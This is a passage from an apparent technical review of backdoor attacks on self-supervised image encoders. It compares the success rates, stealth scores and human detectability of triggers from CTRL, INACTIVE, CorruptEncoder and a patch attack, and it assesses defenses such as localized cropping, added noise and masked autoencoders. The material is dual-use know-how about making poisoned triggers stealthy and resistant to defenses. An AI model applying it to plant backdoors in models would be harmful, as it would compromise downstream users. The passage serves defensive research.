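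Removing the part that keeps the trigger away from the augmentations lowered the ASR from 98–100% to 52–68% on three labeled datasets. This supports the explanation, but the removed part also pushes toward larger color changes. Without the PSNR of the reduced version, we can't tell whether the ASR fell because the trigger resembled an augmentation or because it was fainter.

INACTIVE also doesn't require its trigger to survive augmentation, which is the hardest part of the problem. In the published algorithm, the attack begins after the encoder has finished contrastive training, and the attacker feeds it triggered pictures without cropping or recoloring them. The trigger still has to overcome the encoder's learned tendency to ignore certain image changes. CTRL's trigger does have to survive cropping, so its lower ASR reflects a harder task.

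### Stealth scores

Zhang, Wang and colleagues measured the stealth scores below. PSNR and SSIM are for CIFAR-10. In the inspection test, five trained people judged ImageNet pictures one at a time, and guessing would give a 50% error rate. The ASRs for the patch and CTRL come from Li, Pang and colleagues.

| Attack | Dataset and method | Poisoning rate (whole set) | ASR (%) | PSNR (dB) | SSIM | Human errors (%) |
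|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly placed patch | CIFAR-10, SimCLR | 1% | 33.2 | 16.2 | 0.874 | 4.9 |
| CTRL | CIFAR-10, SimCLR | 1% | 85.3 | 32.4 | 0.903 | 29.2 |
| INACTIVE | CIFAR-10, SimCLR | None (attacker trains) | 99.1 | 35.9 | 0.963 | 49.5 |
| CorruptEncoder | ImageNet-100, MoCo v2 | 0.5% | 72.1–96.2 | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |

People detected CTRL's ripple more than half the time, so calling it "invisible" is an overstatement. INACTIVE's scores are better but depend on the training method. Its average PSNR on CIFAR-10 encoders was only 28.4 dB with MoCo, SimSiam, BYOL and SwAV.

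### Changing the augmentations

If CorruptEncoder depends on random crops, the victim could defend against it by not cropping. Zhang, Liu and colleagues tested this and several milder changes. The table gives percentages for the classifier on 100 other ImageNet classes. Localized cropping takes one crop, enlarges its area slightly and draws the second crop from inside the enlarged area, so the two views cover nearly the same part of the image.

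| Training | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 61.2 | 89.9 |
| No random crops | 31.1 | 2.0 |
| Random crops only, no other augmentation | 44.7 | 69.3 |
| Localized cropping, enlarged by 20% | 56.3 | 0.9 |
| Localized cropping, enlarged by 30% | 58.5 | 17.1 |
| Localized cropping, enlarged by 50% | 61.0 | 84.1 |

Removing random crops stops the attack but halves clean accuracy. Localized cropping at 20% also stops it and lowers clean accuracy by about 5 points. No setting in the table stops the attack without reducing clean accuracy, whereas CutMix in supervised training weakened a patch trigger with no such reduction.

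Li, Pang and colleagues tested a defense against CTRL that adds random noise to the training images. Noise of up to 16 levels out of 255 left the ASR high. At 25 levels, the ASR fell to 16%, not far above the 10% floor, and clean accuracy fell by 2.1 points. The attacker could respond by strengthening the ripple in the training images, though this would make the attack less stealthy. The defender also does not know in advance how much noise is enough.

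A victim can also choose a training method that does not match two views. Saha and colleagues tested two older methods, one that learns by reassembling cut-up pictures and one that learns by guessing how far a picture has been rotated. Their patch had almost no effect on either, but clean accuracy was only about 20%. A masked autoencoder, which learns by filling in hidden parts of a picture, had a clean accuracy of about 65% and averaged 82 false assignments to the target, an ASR of under 2%.

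That comparison is imperfect because the masked autoencoder was a larger network, a vision transformer, and the experimenters fine-tuned all of it on the labeled images instead of training only a classifier on its features. Fine-tuning probably doesn't explain the whole difference, though. When Li, Pang and colleagues fine-tuned an entire encoder with CTRL's backdoor, the ASR fell only from 86.3% to 71.7%.

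A victim who adopts localized cropping to defend against collages might make Saha and colleagues' older, simpler attack work better. Zhang, Liu and colleagues tested localized cropping on CorruptEncoder and a stronger version of it, which both need one view with the object and another with the patch. Saha and colleagues' attack needs the patch in both views. In the 32-pixel example, two independent crops both contain a randomly placed patch about 5% of the time, but two crops that nearly coincide would do so up to 18% of the time.
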